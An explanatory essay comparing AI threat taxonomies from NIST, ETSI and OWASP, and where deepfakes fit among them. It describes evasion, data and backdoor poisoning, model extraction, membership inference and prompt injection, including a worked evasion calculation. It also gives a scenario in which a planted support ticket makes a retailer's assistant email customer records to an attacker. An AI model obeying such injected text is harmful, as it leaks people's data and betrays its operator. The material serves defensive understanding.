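# How threats to AI systems are classified, and where deepfakes and other synthetic media fit

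## What a threat taxonomy is, and which parts of an AI system can be attacked

A threat taxonomy sorts possible attacks into categories by stated criteria. Standards bodies, government agencies and groups of practitioners publish taxonomies for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems can fail under attack in ways that ordinary software does not. A machine-learning model derives its rules from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so a person who controls some of that data, or who knows which inputs the model handles badly, can change its decisions without breaking into anything. The study of these attacks and the defences against them is called adversarial machine learning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out a taxonomy of the attacks for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards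 agency, hoping to give machine-learning researchers and security engineers a common language.

Deepfakes are AI-made pictures, videos and voices that usually imitate real people. They fit awkwardly into threat taxonomies. Some target a machine and others a person. Whether they belong to AI security at all depends a good deal on how we define an attack and what we think is worth protecting.

### The vocabulary of security

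Security specialists use a few everyday words in narrower senses. NIST's *Glossary* collects definitions from the agency's publications, sometimes more than a dozen for one word, with a note that readers should not treat them as "official" or "preferred". A single example, an email spam filter, can illustrate these terms.

An asset is anything of value to a person or an organisation. For the company that runs the filter, the assets include the model and its correct behaviour, which is to put junk in the junk folder. Several definitions in NIST's *asset* entry also include people, image and reputation. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit. The filter has one because it judges a message by its words, which the sender chooses. NIST's *vulnerability* entry includes weaknesses in security procedures and internal controls as well as in the information system, so a careless payment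 routine and faulty code both qualify.

A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm, whether or not it ever happens. In this case, the threat is that spammers will pad their messages with innocent words. Under most of the definitions in NIST's *threat* entry, the harm must come through an information system. An attack is the threat carried out, when the spammer actually sends the padded message. The definitions in NIST's *attack* entry are also about information systems, their resources and the information in them. In NIST's *security control* entry, a control is a safeguard or countermeasure. Retraining the filter on padded messages would be one.

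A threat that is possible in theory may not matter in practice, because an attacker may have nothing to gain from it. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community of software security practitioners, publishes a collaborative guide called the OWASP AI Exchange. Its *AI Security Overview* compares a spam filter with a model that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. Spammers gain from fooling the filter, but patients normally gain nothing from a wrong diagnosis. The guide includes one exception, a diner who fakes a rash to claim compensation from a restaurant.

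*Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Problem Statement* (2025), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, defines the three classic properties that controls protect, including confidentiality and availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access information. An attacker can sometimes violate it just by using a model. They enter one person's record and infer from the details of the output whether that record was in the training data. If the data consisted of criminal histories, finding the record there reveals that the person has been convicted or accused. Availability means that authorised users can reach and use the system when they want. Attackers have designed queries that use so much computation that the service slows for everyone else.

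Integrity means the accuracy and completeness of information and of the methods that process it, but it is harder to define for AI. For example, a small alteration to a stop sign can lead a car's vision model to read it as a speed limit sign. ETSI classifies altered inputs as a threat to integrity, yet later in the same document it says that such an attack need not compromise the system's integrity, because the system behaves as it should while the attacker steers the result from outside. Vassilev and colleagues avoid this problem by defining an integrity violation in terms of purpose, as deliberate interference that makes a system misperform against its intended objectives and produce the predictions the attacker wants.

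### From raw data to a working application

The European Union's AI Act, quoted on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". These outputs cover both predictive and generative AI, which taxonomies usually treat separately. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to its input, as when a filter marks a message as spam. Generative AI produces new material such as text, images or speech. The two overlap, since a generative model can also do predictive work, such as judging whether a product review is favourable.

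ETSI divides a machine-learning system's life cycle into nine stages: data acquisition, data curation, model design, build, training, testing, deployment, results and updates. Suppose a bank wants software that compares a customer's face with the photograph on file. Its developers first collect images of faces, and this training data is the first asset to protect. An attacker can add false examples to it, which is called poisoning, although ETSI points out that careless collection can also spoil a data set without an attacker. During curation the developers clean the images, label them and often add artificial ones, which is a legitimate use of synthetic faces. The labels are now worth protecting too, as is the data the developers hold back for validation and testing.

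The guides differ slightly on design and build. ETSI sees only the generic problems of software development at this stage, while the OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* lists hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training) and the documentation of models and experiments among AI-specific assets. Training then produces the model's parameters, the numerical values that hold what it has learned. ETSI considers training the most critical phase because it fixes the system's baseline behaviour. Parameters are often valuable intellectual property, and a thief who obtains them can also rehearse attacks undetected on a private copy. The quality of testing depends on how well the test data covers the situations the model will meet, including hostile ones.

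Once deployed, the bank's model takes in customers' confidential photographs and outputs decisions that have consequences. OWASP AI Exchange also lists an intangible asset, the model's intended behaviour. In an evasion attack, the attacker supplies an input crafted to make the deployed model decide wrongly. Updates give attackers another opportunity for poisoning because they introduce new parameters.

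The OWASP AI Exchange states that "the model is not the system", and the difference is greatest in products built on large language models, the generative models that read and write text. The same bank might give its staff an assistant built on such a model. The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the software adds to the model's input. Many such products also search company documents for passages relevant to the question and add those to the input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Staff see only their own question, not the instructions and passages added to it. The document collection and its search index therefore become assets, and they are troublesome because the index seldom keeps the access permissions of the original files. Text in a retrieved document can also act as an instruction to the model, against the wishes of the operator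 or user, which is called prompt injection.

If the assistant can send email or change a database, an attacker who manipulates its answers can also manipulate its actions, so the passwords and permissions behind those tools need protection too. OWASP AI Exchange treats this ability to act as a matter of degree, from a camera that opens a door to agents that plan and run in loops without human intervention. Responsibility for security is often split. A company that rents a model from a supplier doesn't train it, but still has to secure its own prompts, documents and tool permissions.

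### Four kinds of document

Publications about attacks on these assets serve different purposes, though people often cite them interchangeably. A taxonomy, such as the one by Vassilev and colleagues, defines categories and the criteria for membership, so that two people who have seen the same incident can give it the same name. A catalogue of attacker techniques records the methods an attacker might use at each step of an operation. The best-known one for AI is ATLAS, from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

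OWASP's Top 10 for large language model applications is a ranked list meant to raise awareness of the most severe risks. The AI Exchange describes it as intentionally incomplete. OWASP also publishes the Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), a checklist of requirements that a reviewer can test an application against, with three levels of verification.

| Kind of document | Main example | Publisher | Typical use |
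|---|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of attacks | *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev and colleagues | NIST | Naming and sorting attacks consistently |
| Catalogue of attacker techniques | ATLAS | MITRE | Tracing how an attacker proceeds |
| Ranked list of top risks | Top 10 for large language model applications | OWASP | Raising awareness and setting priorities |
| Set of requirements | AISVS | OWASP | Checking whether an application is secure |

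Some publications fit more than one of these kinds. The AI Exchange, for example, runs to more than 300 pages and pairs each threat with controls. The kind of document still matters when someone draws a conclusion from an omission. A top ten may leave out deepfakes because its compilers thought ten other risks were more pressing. The omission of deepfakes from a taxonomy that aims to cover a whole field is more significant, though its compilers may have defined the field in a way that excludes them.

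### Synthetic media and deepfakes

Synthetic media are images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. The similar term "synthetic content" comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* (2025) quotes the order's definition, which explicitly includes text. The guidance report is NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which surveys technical methods for making the origin of digital content transparent.

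"Deepfake" is a narrower and less settled term. *Deep* refers to deep neural networks, and *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) explains "deepfake" as a label for images that such networks generate or manipulate. ETSI defines a deepfake as an existing image or video in which one person has been replaced with another's likeness. That wording leaves out cloned voices, which ETSI discusses under a separate heading, and scenes invented from nothing. The AI Act's definition is broader. As worded on the European Commission's *Recital 134* page, it covers pictures, sound recordings and videos, made or altered with AI, that noticeably resemble real people, places, events, entities or "objects" and that a person would wrongly take to be authentic or truthful. The law firm Freshfields highlights the word "objects", which extends the definition beyond imitations of people. The definition does not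 include text, so a forged email in a director's writing style would count as synthetic content under the American order but not as a deepfake under the European act.

Definitions also differ on whether the maker's intent matters. ETSI's definition does not consider intent, and the AI Act's depends on the effect on a viewer. A 2019 Texas election law limited the term to video made with intent to deceive. A parody that some viewers mistake for real footage could therefore count as a deepfake under the AI Act but not under the Texas law. The limits of the AI Act's definition are also unclear, and *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* warns that its exceptions could prove either too broad or too limited.

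The AI Act's test for a deepfake is whether the content would appear authentic *to a person*. Read literally, this excludes a crude synthetic face that a face-matching program accepts but no person would believe is real. For most purposes, a deepfake can be defined more loosely as synthetic media that falsely appears authentic, most often because it imitates a real person.

### One cloned face, two victims

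ETSI says deepfakes can be used for financial fraud and to attack biometric authentication, which checks identity by face, voice or other bodily traits. Two hypothetical cases show how these uses differ. In both, a fraudster uses generative AI to make a fake video of a company's finance director.

In the identity-check case, the fraudster shows the cloned face to the director's bank. An automated system compares it with the photograph on file, finds a match and opens the account without any employee looking at the cloned face.

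In the video-call case, the fraudster uses the same face to call a clerk in the company's finance department and ask for an urgent transfer. The clerk recognises the director's face and makes the payment, and no AI system on the company's side makes any decision.

The most obvious target of the bank fraud is the face-matching model, which gave the wrong answer and whose intended behaviour is on OWASP's list of AI assets. But nobody tampered with the model's training data or parameters. One could equally say that the fraudster attacked the account, and that the model was only a safeguard protecting it.

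On the video call, the clerk's judgement failed, and so did a payment procedure that accepted a familiar face as authorisation for a transfer. NIST's definitions of asset and vulnerability are broad enough to cover the money, the company's reputation and that procedure. Its definitions of attack fit less well, because the calling software carried the picture and sound as it should. In both cases, the director lost control of a likeness and may count as a victim. The generative model that made the face was only a tool if its developer allowed this use, but it was arguably also a target if the fraudster had to defeat a safeguard to produce the likeness.

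## Classifying attacks on models and data

Researchers started to classify attacks on machine learning in the 2000s, when network administrators and email providers were beginning to use it against intruders and spam. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) uses the example of a network intrusion detector, a program that learns from past traffic to label each new event as normal or as an intrusion. The paper reserves "attack" for an action against the learning system and "intrusion" for an action against the computers it protects. In these terms, a fraudster who opens a bank account with a cloned face attacks the face-matching model in order to intrude on the bank.

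### Influence, violation and specificity

Barreno and colleagues classified attacks along three axes. The first is influence over training. In a causative attack, the attacker controls some of the training data and so changes what the model learns. In an exploratory attack, the attacker looks for existing weaknesses in the model without influencing its training. The second axis is the security violation. An integrity attack makes the model accept something harmful as harmless, which is a false negative, and an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes useless. The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks on one or a few items to indiscriminate attacks, in which the attacker seeks any failure in a broad class.

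*The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) counts at least eight classes of attack, since the axes are independent, and illustrates them with a spam filter. In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who wants to advertise watches first sends harmless messages containing the advertisement's words in a different order. A filter that only counts words learns that these words are innocent and later lets the advertisement through. In a causative availability attack, someone sends spam full of ordinary words, so that the retrained filter associates those words with spam and blocks real mail. In an exploratory integrity attack, a spammer disguises a message until the existing filter misses it. Flooding an inbox is an exploratory availability attack. Each attack can be targeted or indiscriminate, such as blocking one expected email or blocking most email.

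The two papers define availability differently. The 2006 paper included both false positives and false negatives, so a filter that let all spam through would have counted as unavailable. In the 2010 paper, an availability attack is a denial of service, usually caused by false positives, in which the filter rejects legitimate messages.

The researchers also used the axes in a mathematical model that treats an attack as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure, which produces a classifier from training data, and the classifier is then applied to new data. A causative attacker can alter both the training data and the new data, while an exploratory attacker can alter only the new data. The influence axis therefore determines which moves the attacker has, and the other two axes determine which of the classifier's errors harm the defender most.

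The scheme had no place for an attacker who wants to learn a secret. Huang, Joseph and colleagues acknowledged this gap in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), which has the same title as NIST's taxonomy, and added privacy as a third security violation. In a privacy violation, an attacker uses a model's responses to infer confidential information. Three of the five authors had also worked on the 2006 paper.

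### NIST's five dimensions

Vassilev and colleagues wanted to unify such earlier schemes under a standard terminology. They classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Stage and capabilities now cover influence over training, and goals cover the security violation. Specificity is no longer a dimension, although it still appears in names such as "targeted poisoning". The main addition is the attacker's knowledge. Barreno and colleagues had assumed that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, as security researchers often do as a precaution.

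Vassilev and colleagues divide the life cycle into training and deployment, whereas ETSI uses nine stages. The attacker's goals are to disrupt availability, violate integrity or compromise privacy. For generative AI, they add misuse, which means getting around technical restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. They use "privacy" in place of "confidentiality", and the term covers the model's secrets, such as its parameters, as well as the people in the training data.

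Capabilities are what the attacker can control or access. For predictive AI, these include the training data, the model's parameters, the learning algorithm's source code and the inputs to the finished model, which the taxonomy calls testing data. Some attackers have only query access, meaning they can send inputs and see the results. The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete in white-box attacks, through partial in grey-box attacks, to little or none in black-box attacks. White-box attackers are rare in practice, but researchers study them to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

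NIST finished this edition in March 2025, and it remains the latest finished version. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition for public comment until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents, AI systems that act through software tools, and adds a separate index of attacks on them. NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where it used to write "AI". The draft's abstract otherwise describes the taxonomy in almost the same words as before, with the same stages, goals, capabilities and knowledge.

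### A worked example of evasion

Suppose that a spam filter is a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature of a message by a weight and adds up the results. This one looks at three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the amount of sales language, the amount of vocabulary that the recipient's own contacts use, and the number of links. The weights are 1, −2 and 0.5. If the total is above zero, the message goes to the junk folder, so zero is the decision boundary. A message with the features (0.55, 0.2, 0.4) scores

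1 × 0.55 − 2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.35

and the filter junks it.

The spammer knows the weights and wants to get the message through with changes that are as small as possible. Features with positive weights should go down, and the feature with the negative weight should go up. If each feature moves by an amount ε in the right direction, every change lowers the score, and the total drop is

ε × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 3.5ε.

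The score starts at 0.35, so it reaches zero when ε is 0.1. The altered message has the features (0.45, 0.3, 0.3) and scores 0.45 − 0.6 + 0.15 = 0. This puts it on the boundary, and a slightly larger change will deliver it to the inbox. If the spammer altered only the second feature, they would have to change it by 0.175 to reach the boundary.

In general, the change needed in each feature is the score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values. That sum grows with the number of features, which helps explain why image classifiers are so easy to fool. With 3,500 features, each with a weight of 1 or −1, a score of 0.35 would fall to zero if each feature changed by only 0.0001. Neural networks are not linear, but their gradients can be used in a similar way to the weights, because a gradient measures how a small change in each input affects the output. As Vassilev and colleagues recount,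 two groups of researchers independently used gradients this way in 2013.

The example is simpler than real spam because spammers edit messages, not features, and a change to the wording may alter several features at once. Vassilev and colleagues note that methods developed for images often fail in security applications for this reason. They produce combinations of features that no working program or real network traffic could have.

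The padded message falls under NIST's five dimensions as follows.

| Dimension | Main possibilities | The padded message |
|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive or generative AI | Predictive, because the filter assigns a label |
| Stage | Training or deployment | Deployment, because the filter has finished learning |
| Goal | Availability, integrity, privacy or, for generative AI, misuse | Integrity, because the filter accepts spam as legitimate |
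| Capabilities | Control of training data, model, source code or inputs; query access | Control of inputs, because the spammer writes the message |
| Knowledge | White-box, grey-box or black-box | White-box, because the spammer knows the filter completely |

If the spammer did not know the weights and had to send trial messages to see which got through, only the last two rows would change. The spammer would also need query access, and the attack would be black-box. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

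The altered input in an evasion attack is called an adversarial example. With images, the alteration is often too small for a person to notice, but it can be visible. Researchers have printed patterned spectacle frames that led a face-recognition system to mistake the wearer for somebody else. Real attackers tend to use cruder methods than researchers do. In a study described by Vassilev and colleagues, Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, made with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring instead of mathematical optimisation. NIST's examples of real-world evasion include people who wore masks or wigs, or used deepfakes, to get past a face-recognition service.

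### Poisoning and backdoors

In data poisoning, the attacker adds or modifies some of the training examples to corrupt what a model learns, whereas evasion exploits what the model has already learned. The security property that poisoning violates depends on the attacker's purpose. Poisoning that makes the model worse at everything violates availability because the model becomes too unreliable to use, as when a spam filter junks half of all legitimate mail. The owner can usually detect this damage with ordinary measures of accuracy.

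Targeted poisoning violates integrity by changing the model's decision on only a few inputs. It is much harder to detect because the model performs normally on everything else. Huang and colleagues tested a gradual version on a system that monitors network traffic for floods of malicious requests. Each week the system learned what normal traffic looked like, and the simulated attacker added a little more junk traffic. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the system missed many more floods within a few weeks. Growth of 1% or 2% took far longer to have the same effect but was harder to notice.

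In both kinds of data poisoning, the attacker may or may not control the labels. For example, a security company might accept suspicious files from the public but label them with its own antivirus software. An attacker who can submit files but not label them has to use clean-label poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction "label limit" and list it among attackers' capabilities, although it describes something the attacker can't do.

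Backdoor poisoning teaches a model to respond to a secret trigger. In 2017, Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some training images and relabeled those images as a class of their choice. The model learned to associate the patch with that class and then misclassified any image that contained it. Other researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers for face recognition. A backdoor violates integrity. The attacker normally has to control both the training data to plant the trigger and the later input to display it. Vassilev and colleagues know of no other kind of attack that requires control at both points.

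In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters. In federated learning, for example, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send updates to a central server, so a malicious participant can send a harmful update. A supplier can also distribute a model that contains a backdoor. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive further training by the customer. Model poisoning can violate availability or integrity.

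An attacker who controls about 0.001% of the training data can cause failures in generative AI, according to *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, a set of slides (Vassilev, 2025). Still, few cases have been documented outside the laboratory, because it is difficult to gain access to somebody else's training process. Vassilev and colleagues give three examples. Users of Twitter corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours in 2016. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter, and someone submitted variants of a ransomware program to the scanning service VirusTotal, which then misclassified that family of programs. All three systems were attacked after their release, while they were still learning from the public. "Training stage" in NIST's taxonomy therefore refers to the process that an attacker interferes with, whether or not the product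 has launched.

### Attacks that need little more than queries

An attacker without access to the training data or the parameters may still be able to send queries. Energy-latency attacks use computation-heavy queries to slow a service, which violates availability. They require no knowledge of the model's internal workings.

In model extraction, the attacker sends queries to learn about a model's architecture or parameters. Even if the training data stays safe, the owner loses a commercial secret, which NIST counts as a privacy compromise. Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof that an exact copy is impossible, and another that finding even a functionally equivalent model is computationally prohibitive in general. But attackers can often settle for less, such as a different model that performs about as well. Carlini and colleagues used extraction to recover part of the internal structure of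 commercial language models. With a good copy, an attacker can also carry out white-box evasion attacks against the original.

Membership inference, the test of whether a known record was in the training data, needs only query access. One of the most widely used methods relies on the fact that training reduces a model's loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the right answers, on the examples it has seen. The attacker therefore guesses that a record was in the training data if

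loss on the record < average loss on the training data.

The guess will sometimes be wrong, since a model can also do well on an easy example that wasn't in its training data. A more elaborate method compares the target with thousands of imitation models, only some of which were trained on a given record. It takes far more computation, but Vassilev and colleagues report that the two methods are about equally precise when the attacker can tolerate few false alarms. Both methods are classified as attacks on privacy.

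Reconstruction attacks recover the content of the training data. The earliest ones worked on published statistics, not on AI models, and the risk led the US Census Bureau to change how it released the 2020 census results. Some attackers only query the model, while others need its parameters, from which researchers have recovered actual training examples. Model inversion, a related privacy attack, produces a representative example of a class, such as an image similar to those in the training set, without recovering any particular training example. NIST also lists property inference, in which the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of people in it who belong to a certain group.

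Distinguishing between these attacks is useful because a defence against one may not work against another. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn about a single record from a program's output. It protects against membership inference and reconstruction but not model extraction, because it protects the data rather than the model. It has also failed to prevent property inference in tests.

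### One technique, several goals

NIST gives each attack an identifier that begins with "NISTAML". Vassilev expects this index to let people refer to attacks precisely and to help companies build software for checking compliance. The table below contains the whole index but omits the prefix, so NISTAML.018 appears as .018.

| Category | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability violations (.01) | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
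| Integrity violations (.02) | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
| Privacy compromises (.03) | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
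| Misuse violations (.04) | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| Supply chain attacks (.05) | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

The index groups attacks by category, but an attack can belong to more than one, and prompt injection belongs to four. Suppose an attacker writes text that a bank's AI assistant mistakes for an instruction. The attacker could use it to make the assistant carry out a long, pointless task before every answer (harming availability), summarise a document wrongly (violating integrity), disclose its system prompt (compromising privacy) or write something the bank has forbidden (misuse). A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel and can do many different things with them, so an attacker who controls the text has a wide choice of goals, whereas someone who evades a spam filter can change only a label.

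Vassilev and colleagues deliberately list some attacks more than once, because people can use the same technique for different goals. This happens with predictive AI as well as generative AI. For example, clean-label poisoning appears under both availability and integrity in the predictive column. In the older scheme, causative attacks on a spam filter can also violate either integrity or availability, but this isn't treated as an overlap because influence and violation are separate axes of a grid. NIST's five dimensions also form a grid, but some attacks repeat in the index because it lists them under only one dimension, the goal.

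NIST sorts the attacks by goal, so prompt injection has more than one entry. Sorting by technique would give it a single entry, which would suit an engineer designing a defence against it. But a hospital that wants to know all the ways its model might leak patients' records would then have to search every technique for the ones that compromise privacy. The overlap is therefore reasonable, and a reader who wants to count distinct techniques can count the numbers instead of the entries.

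The numbering is inconsistent, however. Prompt injection has the same number in all four places it appears, while model poisoning has three numbers, one each for availability, integrity and the supply chain. Readers of an incident report can therefore learn from NISTAML.026 that somebody altered a model to violate its integrity, but they cannot learn the attacker's goal from NISTAML.018, the number for prompt injection. Black-box evasion and ordinary evasion have separate numbers, although they share a goal and differ in the attacker's knowledge and access. The supply chain is a route by which an attacker reaches the model, not a goal. These are defects in a system for precise reference, even if they do little harm to the definitions.

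The index is also incomplete. Vassilev and colleagues discuss model extraction against generative AI, but the index doesn't list it in the generative column. It also omits two numbers used in their text, NISTAML.016 and NISTAML.017. NIST mentions evasion of generative AI in its release note for the 2025 edition, but the index has no entry for that either. In June 2025, NIST recorded an error on page x of the report, where the index begins, and left the correction for a future revision. Finding out whether the taxonomy covers an attack therefore requires checking the text as well as the index.

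Attacks are also hard to sort by goal because one attacker can have several goals at once. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on SpamBayes, a statistical spam filter, in which the attacker sends emails containing a very large vocabulary. After training on them, the filter treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. The attacker may want both to disrupt the filter and to deliver spam, hoping that annoyed users will switch the filter off and see the attacker's advertisements. Vassilev and colleagues define goals by the system properties that the attacker seeks to violate, which makes this an attack on availability even if the attacker ultimately wants to deliver spam. Some attacks still violate two properties. For example, injected text can make an assistant trick its user into revealing personal information and then pass that information on.

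Under this rule, using a deepfake to fool a face-matching model is an integrity violation, whether the fraudster wants money, revenge or access to a building. The taxonomy covers what went wrong with the model, while other kinds of analysis cover losses to a bank.

### What NIST leaves out

The 2025 edition covers only the most widely studied and currently effective attacks. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,354 papers on adversarial machine learning from 2021 to July 2024. They also don't say how much risk an organisation should accept, because that depends on how the system is used. But they exclude two things on principle.

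The taxonomy excludes failures that involve no adversary. For example, a face-matching model may confuse two brothers because its developers trained it on too few faces. That error is excluded even if it lets the wrong person into an account. Vassilev calls this inherent risk, as opposed to adversarial risk, and includes in it the false statements that language models make without anyone inducing them to. He refers readers to other standards for inherent risk, including NIST's guidance on secure software development for generative AI.

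The exclusion makes sense for a taxonomy of attacks, since there is no attacker whose goals or knowledge can be classified. It is harder to apply to an incident in progress. The bank sees only that the model accepted the wrong face, and may need an investigation to find out whether the cause was poor training data, poisoned training data or a deliberate disguise. NIST's work on incident response is therefore broader. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a notice about a meeting in May, covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

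Vassilev and colleagues also exclude conventional hacking, leaving attacks on the ordinary computers that run AI systems to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. Copying a model's parameters from a server with a stolen password is an ordinary breach, while working them out from the model's answers is model extraction. The owner may lose much the same secret either way, but NIST defines adversarial machine learning by attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and only extraction does that.

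This boundary is less clear in the supply chain. Vassilev and colleagues include only supply-chain attacks that depend on the statistical and data-based properties of machine learning, yet their account of model poisoning also mentions suppliers who add malicious code. In his slides, Vassilev also discusses, under the heading of adversarial machine learning, model file formats that can run an attacker's code when someone opens the file. This is a conventional software vulnerability that doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

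## Classifying attacks on AI applications and agents

Suppose an online retailer gives its staff an assistant built on a large language model. The assistant can send email and search company documents, which include customer records and support tickets that anyone can submit through the retailer's website. An attacker submits a ticket containing an instruction to email customers' details to an outside address. Later, a temporary employee asks the assistant about unresolved complaints. The search returns the ticket, along with customer records that the employee has no permission to open. The assistant treats the ticket's text as an instruction and emails the records to the attacker.

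NIST's taxonomy classifies this as indirect prompt injection, because the attacker planted the text in something the model would read instead of typing it into the assistant, and as a compromise of privacy. Both labels are correct, but they don't explain how the text got in, why the assistant could see the records or how the records got out. Only one of the failures was in the model. The retailer also put public tickets and private records in the same store, lost track of the records' permissions when it built the search index, and let the assistant send email without anyone's approval.

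Memory and tools make these mistakes more harmful. Some assistants keep notes between sessions, and an instruction that gets into the notes can affect every later session, including those of other agents that read the notes. An assistant with tools has permissions that the attacker lacks, and the attacker can use them through the assistant. Security specialists call such a program a confused deputy. Developers also can't list everything an agent might do because, as the OWASP AI Exchange points out, an agent with many tools can combine them in a vast number of ways.

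Classifications of attacks on applications are meant to cover these weaknesses as well as the model's. They sort attacks by asset and point of attack, by severity, or by the attacker's steps.

### By asset and point of attack

The OWASP AI Exchange concentrates on assets specific to AI and refers readers elsewhere for the rest. It divides threats into three types by the point of attack. Development-time threats, such as data poisoning, arise while developers collect data and train or obtain a model. Input threats come from people who supply inputs to the running model and read its outputs. Other runtime threats come from people who get into the running system by another route, for example to steal what its users type.

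The guide also sorts threats by their impact. An attacker may want to disclose, deceive or disrupt, and these goals lead to six impacts. Three are losses of confidentiality, affecting the training and test data, the model, or the input and "augmentation data". Augmentation data is material that the application adds to the input, such as system prompts and retrieved documents. Deceiving damages the integrity of the model's behaviour, and disrupting damages its availability. The sixth impact is harm to assets that aren't specific to AI, such as an ordinary database that the assistant can reach. A misbehaving model can fall under deceiving or disrupting, depending on whether the attacker wants to mislead users or interrupt their work.

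The AI Exchange combines impacts and points of attack in what it calls the AI security matrix, rearranged here.

| Asset and property | During development | Through use of the model | By other routes at runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour, integrity | Data poisoning; model poisoning, directly or through a supplier | Direct and indirect prompt injection; evasion | Poisoning of the deployed model |
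| Training data, confidentiality | Data leak | Disclosure in output; model inversion and membership inference | None |
| Model, confidentiality | Model leak | Copying the model from its inputs and outputs | Leak of the deployed model |
| Model behaviour, availability | None | Resource exhaustion | None |
| Input data, confidentiality | None | None | Input data leak |
| Any asset, any property | Generic development and supply-chain threats | None | Conventional attacks carried in the model's output; generic runtime threats |

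Each row shows several routes to the same harm. For example, someone who wants the training data can break into the developers' database or use membership inference on the finished model. The columns help to divide responsibility, since a company that rents its model depends on the supplier to deal with most of the attacks in the development column.

Because the AI Exchange sorts attacks by asset, it also includes some that NIST leaves out as conventional hacking. For example, it lists copying a model's parameters from a server, since the parameters are an AI asset however the thief obtains them.

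The AI Exchange describes retrieval systems and agents as systems in which existing threats become more serious, rather than giving them a classification of their own. Planting instructions in a document that an assistant retrieves is indirect prompt injection, while planting false information that the assistant will repeat as fact is data poisoning of the document collection. An attacker who can write to the index, which stores text as lists of numbers, may change what the search returns without altering any document. The guide calls this vector index manipulation. Someone who can read the index can try to reconstruct the original text without querying the model.

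The matrix doesn't fully match this account. Under retrieval, "disclosure in output" includes showing users documents they have no permission to read. But the matrix lists disclosure in output only as a threat to training data, and it has no row for augmentation data, although that is one of the six impacts. The retailer's leaked records are augmentation data, so a reader using only the matrix would have trouble placing them.

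### By severity

OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which is separate from the AI Exchange, publishes two ranked lists of ten risks. It released the first list for agents in December 2025 and the current edition of its older list, for language-model applications, in August 2026. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an article by the web security company Invicti, the older list covers a model that works as a component of an application, while the list for agents covers a model that has become an actor, with tools, memory and consequences outside the conversation. Both lists apply to the retailer's assistant, because it works as a component when it answers a question and as an actor when it sends an email.

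| Rank | Language-model applications, 2026 (rank in 2025) | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection (1) | Agent goal hijack |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure (2) | Tool misuse and exploitation |
| 3 | Excessive agency (6) | Identity and privilege abuse |
| 4 | Supply chain (3) | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning (4) | Unexpected code execution |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption (10) | Memory and context poisoning |
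| 7 | Misinformation (9) | Insecure inter-agent communication |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure (7, as system prompt leakage) | Cascading failures |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses (8) | Human-agent trust exploitation |
| 10 | Improper output handling (5) | Rogue agents |

OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications reorders the ten risks from the 2025 list and redefines several of them. Hidden context exposure used to concern only the system prompt and now covers anything in the model's context that the user can't see, such as descriptions of its tools. Unbounded consumption rose the most. OWASP had presented it as denial of service, but now emphasises that an attacker can trigger very expensive computation at almost no cost. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP broadened it, so a lower rank doesn't necessarily mean that a risk has shrunk.

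The entries include techniques (prompt injection), results (sensitive information disclosure) and design faults (excessive agency, in which developers give a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs). A single attack can therefore match several entries. This overlap matters little in a list meant to raise awareness, but it makes attacks awkward to count by entry.

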